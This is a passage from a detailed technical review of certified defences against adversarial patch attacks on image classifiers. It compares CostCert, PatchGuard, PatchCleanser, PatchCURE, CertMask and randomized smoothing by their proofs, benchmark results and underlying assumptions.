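Both tests can use the gaps between the true label and its k strongest rivals. Pairwise comparison passes a region if fewer than k rivals have a gap of Δ or less, which is the same as requiring the largest of the k gaps to exceed Δ. CostCert requires the sum of the k gaps to exceed Δ, with negative gaps counted as zero. The sum can't be smaller than the largest gap, so every region that passes pairwise comparison also passes CostCert.

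Zhou and colleagues prove this by counting labels. Suppose pairwise comparison finds m threats in a region, with m less than k. The n − 1 rivals already level with or ahead of the true label are all threats, which leaves m − n + 1 threats among the labels below it. The attacker has to lift k − n + 1 of these lower labels. Because m is less than k, at least one of the lifted labels is not a threat, and its gap alone is greater than Δ. The total change required is therefore also greater than Δ.

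The reverse is false. The paper argues this by adding one more label to an image that pairwise comparison can certify, but its panda picture is a simpler counterexample. The two gaps there are both 2 and the budget is 3, so neither gap exceeds the budget but their sum does.

For k = 1 there is only one gap, so the largest gap equals the sum. Both tests then reduce to the regional check and certify the same images. Accordingly, CostCert and the unmasked version of PatchGuard have identical certified accuracy at k = 1 in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

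For larger k, the gain depends on how similar the k gaps are. Their sum is at most k times the largest gap, so the cost test can pass a region only if the largest gap is more than Δ/k. Unanimous photos gain the most because their gaps are all equal, which makes the sum exactly k times the largest. The gain is smaller when a photo has several strong rivals. In the 40-vote example, the gaps for k = 3 are 0, 10 and 18, so their sum of 28 is only about one and a half times the largest.

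The comparison holds only when both tests use the same votes. With its mask, PatchGuard can certify some images that CostCert can't. Zhou and colleagues say CostCert could also work on top of a masked classifier, but they have not tested the combination.

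## Measured certified accuracy from top 1 to top 10

CostCert provably certifies every image that pairwise comparison can certify from the same votes, but the proof doesn't show how many more it certifies in practice. Zhou and colleagues measured this on three datasets. On ImageNet with k = 5, the share of photos CostCert certified was 11 to 17 percentage points higher than with pairwise comparison of the same votes, and 3 to 6 points higher than with PatchGuard with masking.

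### How the tests worked

Zhou and colleagues tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, 12,630 traffic signs from GTSRB and 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a picture size of 32 × 32 pixels. They resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so each one gives 224 strips. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B, which uses 16-pixel tiles, on strips 19 pixels wide, with the training settings of Salman and colleagues.

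The attacker gets one square patch. On ImageNet it is 23, 32 or 39 pixels wide and covers 1%, 2% or 3% of the image. On the other two datasets it is 14 or 35 pixels wide and covers 0.4% or 2.4% of the image. At CIFAR-100's original resolution, these patches would be 2 × 2 and 5 × 5 pixels.

The top-k certification code for PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet isn't public, so Zhou and colleagues wrote their own version of PatchGuard and ran it with and without its mask. All the methods used votes from the same network. CostCert and unmasked PatchGuard also rank the labels identically, so any difference between their certified accuracies comes from the analysis alone. Masking changes the ranking, so it also changes the clean accuracy.

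The 1,048 seconds for analysing the ImageNet votes exclude training the network and running it on 11.2 million ablations.

### From first place to the top five on ImageNet

These are the main ImageNet results, in per cent. "No mask" and "masked" are the two versions of PatchGuard. CostCert has the same clean accuracy as the no-mask version.

| k | Patch width (pixels) | Clean, no mask | Clean, masked | Certified, no mask | Certified, masked | Certified, CostCert |
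|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 70.3 | 69.4 | 46.1 | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 32 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| 1 | 39 | 70.3 | 68.5 | 37.0 | 40.0 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 23 | 80.2 | 79.0 | 53.1 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 32 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 47.2 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| 2 | 39 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 42.8 | 48.7 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 23 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 69.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 39 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 58.3 | 64.0 |

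For k = 1, PatchGuard with its mask certifies the most photos. With the smallest patch, it certifies 48.1%, compared with 46.1% for CostCert. The attacker has to raise only one rival label above the true one, so CostCert has no double counting to correct, but masking still removes votes that the attacker has concentrated in neighbouring strips.

The order reverses for k = 5. With a 39-pixel patch, CostCert certifies 64.0% of photos, masked PatchGuard 58.3% and unmasked PatchGuard 47.2%. Unmasked PatchGuard does worst because it counts the attacker's 57 votes in full for every rival. The mask limits what any one rival can gain, which recovers many of the lost certificates. However, masked PatchGuard still checks the rivals separately, and its mask also removes votes for the true label. The mask's benefit and these drawbacks roughly cancel at k = 2, where CostCert and masked PatchGuard are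 within a point of each other.

Certified accuracy rises with k partly because more photos have the true label in the top k even without an attack. Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy removes most of this effect. With a 32-pixel patch, unmasked PatchGuard certifies 58% of the photos it gets right for k = 1 and 59% for k = 5, while CostCert's share rises from 58% to 76%. Under pairwise comparison, then, a longer list makes more answers correct but barely raises the share of correct answers that are certified.

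CostCert also loses less certified accuracy as the patch grows. Widening the patch from 23 to 39 pixels gives the attacker 16 more votes. For k = 5, this lowers certified accuracy by 5.6 points for CostCert, 8.2 for masked PatchGuard and 11.3 for unmasked PatchGuard.

Masking lowers clean accuracy more when the list is longer. With a 39-pixel patch, accuracy drops by 1.8 points for k = 1 and 3.3 points for k = 5. A likely reason is that a true label in third or fourth place often has only a few votes. If those votes come from neighbouring strips, one mask can remove them all, leaving the label tied with hundreds of others that have none.

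### Traffic signs and CIFAR-100

The other two datasets show the same pattern. Masked PatchGuard leads slightly for k = 1, and CostCert leads from k = 2 to k = 5. These are the results for k = 5 with 35-pixel patches, in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean, no mask | Clean, masked | Certified, no mask | Certified, masked | Certified, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 53.3 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
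| GTSRB | 94.3 | 88.4 | 48.1 | 58.4 | 66.8 |

Masking lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points on traffic signs, compared with 2.2 on CIFAR-100. An experiment by Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, suggests why. They trained a small convolutional network on GTSRB and hid one square of each sign at a time. Hiding a square near the border lowered accuracy by about 3%, but hiding one over the centre raised the error rate to 50–59%, because the centre contains the digits or pictogram that distinguish one sign from another. PatchGuard masks votes instead of pixels, but the most useful votes probably also come from neighbouring strips near the centre, where a single mask can remove many of them.

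A top-five guarantee is less informative for GTSRB than for ImageNet. Five labels are 12% of GTSRB's 43 classes but only 0.5% of ImageNet's 1,000, and a car has to act on one reading of a sign. For the top prediction alone, CostCert certifies 30.1% of the signs against 35-pixel patches, with 73.0% clean accuracy. Saxena and colleagues used PatchCleanser, a defence that checks whether predictions agree when different parts of the image are hidden. They certified 60.0% against patches covering the same share of the image, with 93.7% clean accuracy. They tested only 2,000 images, and PatchCleanser certified just 4.8% without special training. Even so, the difference is so large that strip voting looks like a poor choice for a system that needs a single answer about a traffic sign.

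### Patches up to 112 pixels wide

Zhou and colleagues also widened the patch from 16 to 112 pixels in steps of 16, for k = 5 and k = 10. CostCert's certified accuracy fell almost linearly, while PatchGuard's fell faster. At 96 pixels, CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and k, and both versions of PatchGuard certified none. (A 96-pixel square covers 18% of the image. The CostCert paper gives the share as 16% in one place and about a quarter in another.)

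PatchGuard's certified accuracy had to be zero because a 96-pixel patch touches more than half of the strips. CostCert certifies any image whose true label always keeps c clean votes with (k + 1) × c > 224, so 38 of the 110 untouched votes are enough for k = 5 and 21 for k = 10. An image can therefore be certified even if most of the untouched strips vote for other labels.

The contrast is so large at 96 pixels because that size is just past the 94-pixel limit for pairwise comparison. For small stickers, the results at 23 to 39 pixels are a better guide to what CostCert adds.

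At this patch size, some images are probably impossible for any method to recover. Xiang and colleagues used a 96-pixel block to hide the entire main object in several ImageNette photos, including ones of a golf ball and a parachute. They considered these photos almost impossible to classify.

### How much comes from the base classifier

CostCert's results are well above the top-five figures published for earlier defences on ImageNet, but those defences used older networks. This table compares the results in per cent. Clean accuracy is for the 32-pixel setting.

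| Method (k = 5) | Base classifier | Clean | Certified, 23 pixels | Certified, 32 pixels | Certified, 39 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet, as published | BagNet | 83.6 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| PatchGuard with mask, as published | BagNet-17 | 76.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| PatchGuard without mask | ViT-B | 87.7 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 47.2 |
| PatchGuard with mask | ViT-B | 85.1 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 58.3 |
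| CostCert | ViT-B | 87.7 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 64.0 |

With a 32-pixel patch, CostCert certifies 13.5 percentage points more of the photos than the published version of PatchGuard. Running PatchGuard on ViT-B instead of BagNet-17 accounts for 9.3 points of this gain, and replacing masked PatchGuard with CostCert adds the other 4.2. With a 39-pixel patch, the change of model adds 8.7 points and the change of certificate adds 5.7, so the certificate accounts for a larger share of the gain with the larger patch.

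The 9.3 points can't be attributed to the network alone, because the voting and training also differ. The ViT-B version counts one vote per strip, while the BagNet version adds up fractional scores. Xiang and colleagues also gave BagNet-17 extra training with parts of its evidence masked. They couldn't use this training with strips, because a strip-based network trains on only a sample of each image's strips.

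A more accurate network doesn't make up for a loose analysis. Without a mask, pairwise comparison on ViT-B certifies 47.2% of photos against a 39-pixel patch, slightly less than the 49.6% that PatchGuard certified with BagNet-17 and a mask in 2020. Yet when there is no attack, ViT-B has the true label in its top five for 11 percentage points more of the photos. Similarly, Clipped BagNet's clean accuracy was 7 points higher than PatchGuard's, but it certified about a fifth as many photos against a 32-pixel patch.

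CostCert's lead over unmasked PatchGuard on ViT-B is the best estimate of what CostCert's analysis contributes, since the two methods have the same votes and predictions. For k = 5, this lead is 11.1, 14.3 and 16.8 points for the three patch sizes.

### Checks by other groups

All of CostCert's results come from one research group, which also wrote the versions of PatchGuard in the comparison. For k = 1, the results can be checked against those of other groups. Zhou and colleagues certified 41.0% against 32-pixel patches without a mask, compared with 38.3% for Salman and colleagues and 41.4% for Li and colleagues, who used ViP. All three used networks of the same size. The similar figures suggest that the base classifier and the votes are sound.

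No other group appears to have published such a check for larger k by early December 2026, although Zhou and colleagues released a replication package. Their later work covers certified detection, in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), and recovery of only the first-ranked label, in *MRCert*. Other groups have recently concentrated on masking. For instance, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare their defence with PatchCleanser in *CertMask*.

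For any network, the proof guarantees that CostCert certifies at least as many images as unmasked PatchGuard from the same votes, but the size of its advantage could vary. Zhou and colleagues tested one architecture, with one trained network per dataset, and a network whose votes from different strips agree less often might benefit less. No proof guarantees CostCert's lead over masked PatchGuard. Its 0.3-point lead for k = 2 with 32-pixel patches could easily disappear with another network, but its leads of 3 to 8 points for k = 5 with patches covering 1% or more of the image are less likely to.

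The effect of strip width is also untested for larger k; Zhou and colleagues used only 19-pixel strips. Wider strips left certified top-1 accuracy unchanged in the tests by Salman and colleagues, but they might raise certified accuracy for k = 5, since the attacker has to divide the extra votes among five rivals.

The experiments also used only square patches. A patch's height makes no difference with vertical strips, so the results for 32-pixel squares also hold for a band 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. A patch 64 pixels wide and 16 high has the same area as a 32-pixel square but touches 82 strips instead of 50, so the certified accuracy against it is the lower figure for a 64-pixel square.

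For k = 5 and a 39-pixel patch, 23.7% of ImageNet photos have the true label in the top five but no certificate from CostCert. An attacker who could freely choose the votes touched by the patch could displace the true label in nearly all of these photos, with ties accounting for the only exceptions. Zhou and colleagues did not attack the defended classifier with real patches, so it is unknown how many of these photos a real patch could defeat.

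## Masking and randomized smoothing as other routes to a guarantee

Strip voting gives the base classifier only a narrow strip of the photo at a time, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. Masking defences cover one small area at a time and give the classifier the rest. They certify that the true label ranks first for far more photos than voting does, but no published masking method appears to certify more photos as k grows. Randomized smoothing offers top-k certificates, but only for changes much smaller than a patch.

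### Two rounds of masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, start with a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. A patch p pixels wide can start at any of n − p + 1 columns in a photo n pixels wide. With g masks along each side, each mask has to deal with s of these starting columns, so the stride s and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / g, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1

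The default is g = 6, which gives 36 masks. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel photo, s is 33 and each mask is 64 pixels wide.

The defence then labels a photo as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and pick out every mask that gave a different one.
3. To each of these dissenting views, add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting labels agree, return that label.
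4. If no dissenting view passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

To certify a clean photo, the defender checks that the classifier gives the true label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases where the two masks are the same, so the check takes 666 passes through the network.

The proof covers each way the defence could return a wrong label. The first-round views can't all get the same wrong label, because at least one mask hides the patch and that view gets the true label. A dissenting view with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The result is identical to a doubly masked clean photo, which the classifier labels correctly. If the most common label is wrong, the view that hides the patch is a dissenter. All its second-round views are free of the patch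 and get the true label, so the defence returns that label before it reaches step 4.

### Why masking certifies more first places

Two masks leave at least 84% of the photo visible, compared with 8.5% for a 19-pixel strip, so the classifier can be an ordinary network. Against 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, PatchCleanser with ViT-B certifies 62.1% of photos and reaches 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Strip voting with a ViT-B certifies 41.0%, or 43.5% with PatchGuard's mask.

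Masking also certifies a larger share of the photos it gets right, 74% compared with 58% for unmasked strip voting. The attacker never gets a block of votes to reassign, so the true label doesn't need a large lead, but the network must classify all 666 views correctly. Networks can learn to do this. When Xiang and colleagues trained a ResNet on photos with two random squares blanked out, its certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 41.6% to 53.0%. ViT-B gained less, from 59.4% to 62.1%, because it already coped well with missing areas.

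Later work improved the training further. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps PatchCleanser's masks and proof but trains the classifier on masks that are especially harmful to it. Lyu and colleagues quote 64.9% certified accuracy for this kind of training, under the name MSGreedyCutout, on the ImageNet photos with the same patch size. Saxena and colleagues trained a traffic sign classifier on pairs of the defence's own masks, which also helped against real patches. Accuracy under attack was 85.7%, compared with 74.6% for PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet-50.

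Larger patches need larger masks, and certified accuracy falls gradually as patches grow. PatchCleanser certifies 46.1% of ImageNet photos against 64-pixel patches and 20.5% against 112-pixel patches. At the larger size, strip voting with 19-pixel strips can't certify first place for any photo. The defender has to choose the mask size in advance, and the proof no longer holds if no mask covers the patch. If the defender overestimates and uses masks sized for four times the patch's true area, clean accuracy barely changes and certified accuracy stays above that of every defence published before PatchCleanser.

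### Does unanimity rule out a top-k guarantee?

Masking defences like PatchCleanser can certify top-k predictions, because a label that provably comes first is also provably in the top k. An app could put PatchCleanser's label first and fill the other places with any other labels, and every certified photo would then be k-certified for every k. Zhou and colleagues state in the CostCert paper that masking defences cannot certify top-k predictions, because the proof relies on every masked view giving the true label, but this claim is too strong if taken literally.

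This simple list does well against CostCert:

| Patch width (pixels) | PatchCleanser, first place | CostCert, k = 2 | CostCert, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 66.4% | 57.2% | 69.6% |
| 32 | 62.1% | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| 39 | 59.0% | 49.5% | 64.0% |

When the list has two labels, masking certifies about nine percentage points more of the photos than CostCert, and its guarantee is stronger. With five labels, CostCert certifies 3 to 5 points more than masking. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two groups trained their networks differently.

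PatchCleanser has no way to certify more photos when k is larger. If the classifier predicts "beaver" instead of "marmot" on one of the 666 views, the photo loses its certificate, even if "marmot" was a close second in that view. Counting the masked views as votes doesn't solve the problem. A 32-pixel patch usually fits under only one of the 36 masks, so the attacker controls up to 35 votes and leaves one clean vote. By CostCert's formula for unanimous photos, k must exceed 35/1, so the smallest k that could be certified is 36.

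A different rule can work, however, based on a defence for photos that contain several objects. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to each one. For a ranked list, the question could be "Is this label among the classifier's first two?" If the answer is the same in all 666 clean views, PatchCleanser's theorem guarantees that no patch can change it. The defence returns every label whose answer is yes. Suppose "marmot" is among the first two labels in every view, and only k different labels appear in the first two places across all the views. The returned set then always includes "marmot" and never has more than k members, so the photo is k-certified.

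If "marmot" and "beaver" are the top two labels in every view but sometimes swap places, this rule certifies the photo for k = 2, whereas PatchCleanser can't certify it at all. Masking can therefore give a top-k guarantee in principle, but no experiment appears to have tested this rule, so it is unknown whether it would help much in practice. The second-ranked label may vary so much between views that the set becomes too large. The rule also shares a flaw with pairwise comparison, because it assumes that the attacker could bring every doubtful label into the list at once.

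Some photos seem well suited to a rule that returns a short list of labels. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 100% for some ImageNet classes, such as hamsters, but only 4% for "Appenzeller" and "screen". ImageNet has other Swiss mountain dogs that resemble an Appenzeller, and it lists "monitor" separately from "screen". When labels are this similar, predictions can easily fail to be unanimous, but a short list might include both labels.

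### Making masking faster

An ordinary ViT-B classifies about 192 photos per second in tests by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, and PatchCleanser manages 2.1. PatchCURE reduces this cost by masking inside the network instead of masking the photo. It works in three steps:

1. Run the first part of the network once, with attention limited to small groups of tiles. In one version, each group is a single column of tiles, 16 pixels wide and as tall as the photo.
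2. Work out which of the resulting features a patch could affect. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three of the 14 columns.
3. Apply PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks to the features, and run only the rest of the network on each masked copy.

If the split comes at the end of the network, the repeated part is very small and the defence is almost as fast as an undefended classifier. If it comes at the start, PatchCURE becomes much like PatchCleanser. These are the ImageNet results for 32-pixel patches, all with ViT-B:

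| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (top 1) | Photos per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, split at the end | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, split at the start, column groups | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCURE, split at the start, 2 × 2 groups | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| ViP (strip voting) | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
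| Smoothed transformer (strip voting) | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |

PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its own paper because this version wasn't pretrained on extra data. It still certifies about 20 points more than strip voting, so extra data can't explain masking's lead.

The fast version of PatchCURE is the more surprising result because it also divides the photo into narrow columns. A strip-voting defence reduces each strip to one label, while PatchCURE keeps all of a column's features and combines them in the last layer. It certifies more photos than either voting defence and runs more than 200 times as fast, so there is little reason to use strip voting in an application that needs only the first label.

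### CertMask and the missing second round

CertMask, which Lyu and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, aims to avoid the second round. It places masks so densely that several, six in the main tests, hide each possible patch. Its reported certified accuracy on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches is 75.5%, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's.

If all the views agree, the defense returns their label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly six times, it returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common label. The idea is that the six views that hide the patch will all give the true label, while the views the attacker controls give something else.

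But an attacker can imitate this pattern. Suppose the classifier outputs "marmot" for the six views that hide one corner of a photo, "toaster" for the six that hide the opposite corner, and "beaver" for all the others. The photo could show a marmot with a patch in the first corner or a toaster with a patch in the second, and no rule based only on these labels can be right in both cases. PatchCleanser resolves the conflict by hiding both corners at once, which removes the patch in either case.

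The proofs in CertMask and its extended version by Lyu and colleagues show that the masks cover every patch, but not that the combining rule then returns the true label. A real patch might not be able to produce the pattern above, but a certificate requires proof that none can.

CertMask's figures suggest that it measures something weaker than recovery. Its 75.5% is close to the 74.3% of ImageNet photos that Xiang and colleagues found a masking defence can certify, at most, for detection alone, which requires correct labels only under single masks. Covering each 39-pixel patch with six identical masks also gives 78.6%, the same as covering it once. When only one view is free of the patch, counting labels can't identify the right label. Until someone supplies the missing proof, the 13.4-point gain should not count as an improvement in certified recovery.

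The claimed saving in time is doubtful too. Lyu and colleagues say CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks and PatchCleanser's in proportion to the square of that number. But by CertMask's formula, sixfold coverage with 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 masked views when their predictions all agree, and at most 666 otherwise.

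PatchCleanser's appendix also contains a faster rule that does have a proof. When two masked views get different labels, the defence applies both masks together and drops whichever view's label doesn't match the new one. On a certified photo, this never drops a view that hides the patch. Each double-masked pass removes one view, so 36 masks require at most 36 + 35 = 71 passes. Certified accuracy stays the same, and clean accuracy is slightly lower.

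### Top-k certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing ranks labels by how often a classifier predicts them on randomly altered copies of an image. Both top-k certificates by Jia and colleagues described earlier use this method, one for faint changes to the whole image and the other for arbitrary changes to a few pixels. They predate CostCert and already bound the combined probability of a group of rival labels.

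For faint changes, the random alteration is Gaussian noise of strength σ added to every pixel. Let p₀ be a lower limit on the true label's probability, and let S be an upper limit on the combined probability of the j weakest of the k strongest rivals. The true label stays in the top k under any change of size R if, for at least one j from 1 to k,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − R/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) + R/σ) / j

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The left side is the lowest probability the attacker can give the true label, and the right side is the highest average probability the attacker can give the group.

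In an example with k = 2 and σ = 0.5, the true label has probability 0.8 and two rivals have 0.1 each. The bound for one rival alone (j = 1) certifies changes up to R = 0.53. The bound for both together (j = 2) certifies changes up to 0.64, because any probability the attacker gives to one rival can't also go to the other.

These guarantees are probabilistic because the defender can classify only a random sample of the altered copies, as with the scattered-pixel defence that preceded strip voting. The limits for p₀ and S therefore hold with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

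A bigger problem is that the certified changes are much smaller than those a patch can make. R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues certified 62.8% of ImageNet photos for the top five against changes smaller than 0.5. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of about 1.73, and doing this to a 32×32-pixel square is a change of about 55. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it would make the picture unrecognisable long before the guarantee covered a change of 55.

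The method for arbitrary pixels is closer to the patch attack, since the attacker may set each chosen pixel freely. It certified 69.2% of ImageNet photos for the top three against changes to five pixels, but a 32 × 32 patch covers 1,024. Even if every random view that misses the patch gives the true label, the share of views that show any of it must stay below k/(k + 1), the same limit as for strips. Each view can therefore show at most 33 of the image's 50,176 pixels for k = 1 and 86 for k = 5, whereas a strip 19 pixels wide shows 4,256.

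### Certified detection

Detection needs only one round of masks. In the usual scheme, the system warns if any masked view gets a different label from the full photo, and the defender certifies a photo if all its masked views get the true label. HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, also certifies photos with some wrong views if the classifier's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold. To keep the guarantee, the system also warns when a view agrees with the full photo but has low confidence. The attacker can't alter the view that hides the patch. If the patch causes a wrong label for the full version of a certified photo, that view either disagrees with the label or agrees with low confidence, so the system warns in both cases. On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, HiCert cut the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 points for ViP to 0.1. A higher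 threshold certifies more photos but causes more false alarms, and at the highest setting the system warns about every photo.

### The routes compared

The clean accuracies below are for ImageNet with 32-pixel patches and, unless marked otherwise, for the first label.

| Route | Type of guarantee | Top-k support | Patch size needed to make predictions? | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting with CostCert | Recovery, certain | Yes, and larger k certifies more photos | No, only for the proof | 70.3% (top five: 87.7%) |
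| Strip voting with PatchGuard's mask | Recovery, certain | Yes, by pairwise comparison | Yes | 68.9% (top five: 85.1%) |
| PatchCleanser | Recovery, certain | Only what follows from first place | Yes | 83.9% |
| PatchCURE | Recovery, certain | Only what follows from first place | Yes | 76.3% to 82.5% in the versions above |
| CertMask | Mask coverage proved, recovery not proved | None shown | Yes | 84.5% |
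| Randomized smoothing | Recovery, with a stated confidence | Yes, with a shared limit on rivals | No, but the certified changes are too small for patches | No comparable patch result |
| HiCert | Detection, certain | None | Yes | That of the base classifier, before false alarms |

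## What the guarantee assumes and what it leaves the attacker free to do

CostCert's proof depends on correctly counting the votes that a patch can touch. The count assumes that each ablation casts at most one vote and that the attacker controls a single patch region of known size. The proof also assumes that the attacker can choose every touched vote freely, which may be more than a real patch can do. Even when the assumptions hold, CostCert guarantees only that the true label is among the top k predictions and doesn't restrict the other labels there.

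### Base classifiers that vote for several labels

In some experiments, Levine and Feizi let an ablation vote for every label whose score reaches a threshold θ, or for none if no score does. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.3 raised the best certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, possibly because many strips of a digit image are entirely black and could now cast no vote. On CIFAR-10, the gain was less than one percentage point.

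The scores add up to 1, so at most q = ⌊1/θ⌋ labels can reach the threshold θ. The best ImageNet threshold was 0.2, which allows five votes per ablation only if five labels score exactly 0.2 each.

First-place certificates remain valid because a touched ablation still adds at most one vote to any single rival. Top-k certificates need a larger budget. The CostCert paper doesn't treat this case, but its counting argument extends to it. If a region touches t ablations, the attacker has up to q × t votes, of which no rival can receive more than t. The attacker can lift k rivals level with the true label exactly when

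every gap ≤ t, and the sum of the k gaps ≤ q × t

These conditions are sufficient because the attacker can take the rivals one at a time and assign each one's required votes to the touched ablations in rotation. No ablation then votes twice for the same label or casts more than q votes.

Suppose the true label keeps 40 clean votes in a region that touches 50 ablations, and no rival has any. Pairwise comparison gives a smallest certified k of 1,000. The combined test gives much lower values:

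| Votes allowed per ablation | Attacker's total votes | Smallest certified k for the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 4 |
| 5 | 250 | 7 |

If q is at least k, the second condition follows from the first and pairwise comparison is already exact. With five votes per ablation, CostCert would therefore not improve on pairwise comparison for k up to 5. A defender who wants abstentions without the larger budget can let each ablation vote only for its highest-scoring label, and only when that score reaches the threshold.

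### Regions that touch different numbers of ablations

Zhou and colleagues compare the tie cost in every region with the same number Δ, the most ablations that any region can touch. With all 224 wrap-around strips, every region touches exactly Δ ablations, so using one number for all regions does not weaken the guarantee.

The counts differ if the defender skips strips. The fast version by Salman and colleagues uses every tenth strip, which leaves 23 strips if they start at columns 0, 10 and so on up to 220. A 23-pixel patch can touch five, but it touches only four at 171 of its 202 horizontal positions. The count also varies with the patch's position when the defender uses blocks on a fixed grid. If the blocks are 4 pixels wide, a 4 × 4 patch touches one, two or four of them.

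A tighter test compares each region's tie cost with t, the number of ablations the region touches. The published proof still works because it uses Δ only as an upper bound on t.

The proof that CostCert certifies every image that pairwise comparison certifies does need equal counts. It writes a rival's highest possible count as its clean votes plus Δ, although the paper's own definition adds only the ablations that the region touches. A counterexample with 23 strips and a 23-pixel patch shows the difference. C is the correct label and W a wrong one:

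C C C C W C C W C C W C C W C C W C C W C C W

C has 16 votes and W has 7. A patch over the first four strips leaves C with 12, and W can reach only 11. Any five neighbouring strips include at least one W, so the regions that touch five strips also pass. Pairwise comparison therefore certifies first place. CostCert as published finds a gap of 5 votes in the first region, compares it with Δ = 5 and rejects the image for k = 1. Replacing Δ with the region's own strip count, 4, fixes this and restores the general result, since the sum of the gaps can't be smaller than the largest gap. The published experiments are unaffected because they use all 224 strips.

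Skipping strips also causes a problem where the photo wraps around. Since 224 isn't a multiple of 10, the strips that start at columns 220 and 0 are only four columns apart. A 32-pixel patch usually touches five strips, but at the left edge it touches six, starting at columns 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30. Salman and colleagues report the same certified accuracy, 36.9%, for 23-pixel and 32-pixel patches, which suggests they used a budget of five for both. If so, the 32-pixel figure is slightly too high.

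### Several patches and other shapes

Li and colleagues point out that nobody can restrict how many patches a real attacker uses. Their margin rule for first place works for any set of attacks, as long as the defender knows the largest number of votes one attack can change. The tie cost test extends in the same way, because its "region" can be any set of pixels, provided the defender removes every vote those pixels touch.

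For two square patches of width m and strips of width s, the budget is at most 2(m + s − 1). The following figures are for 19-pixel strips and come from this formula and the earlier rule for photos on which all 224 strips agree.

| Pixels under the attacker's control (width × height) | Strips touched | Smallest certified k if all strips agree |
|---|---|---|
| One 32 × 32 patch | 50 | 1 |
| Two 32 × 32 patches | 100 | 1 |
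| Two 39 × 39 patches | 114 | 2 |
| Three 32 × 32 patches | 150 | 3 |
| One 128 × 8 patch | 146 | 2 |
| One 206 × 5 patch | 224 | 1,000 |
| One 5 × 206 patch | 23 | 1 |

Splitting a patch helps the attacker. Two 32-pixel squares have about the same total area as one 45-pixel square, but they can touch 100 strips instead of 63. The defender also has to check about 18,700 pairs of horizontal positions instead of 193 single ones. Patches that are close together share strips, so here too the defender does better to use the number of strips each pair touches than the maximum.

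A 206 × 5 pixel patch covers about 2% of the photo, the same as a 32-pixel square, but it touches every vertical strip, so no prediction can be certified. The guarantee depends less on the patch's shape when the votes come from square blocks. With 75-pixel blocks, the 32-pixel square can change 22% of the votes and the 206 × 5 patch can change 35%.

The size limit is also in pixels, so the same sticker can exceed it when the camera moves closer. Rotating a 32-pixel square by 45 degrees makes it span about 46 columns and touch about 64 strips instead of 50.

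The certificate doesn't cover faint changes to the whole image, because they reach every ablation. When Levine and Feizi tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, their defence was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### Votes that a real patch may not be able to produce

An uncertified image may be safe if no real patch can produce the votes that the attack needs. Such cases are probably more common for larger k, because the attacker then needs the touched strips to vote for several different labels. For example, a 32-pixel patch could show an otter on its left half and a badger on its right half. Of the 50 strips it touches, 16 contain patch pixels only from the left half, 16 only from the right half, and 18 from both, so the patch might well split the votes between two labels. If the patch instead showed five pictures side by side, each about 6 pixels wide, every strip that showed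 one of the middle pictures would also show part of a neighbouring one. Adversarial pixels needn't look like ordinary pictures, so a five-way split isn't ruled out, but such a patch should be harder to make.

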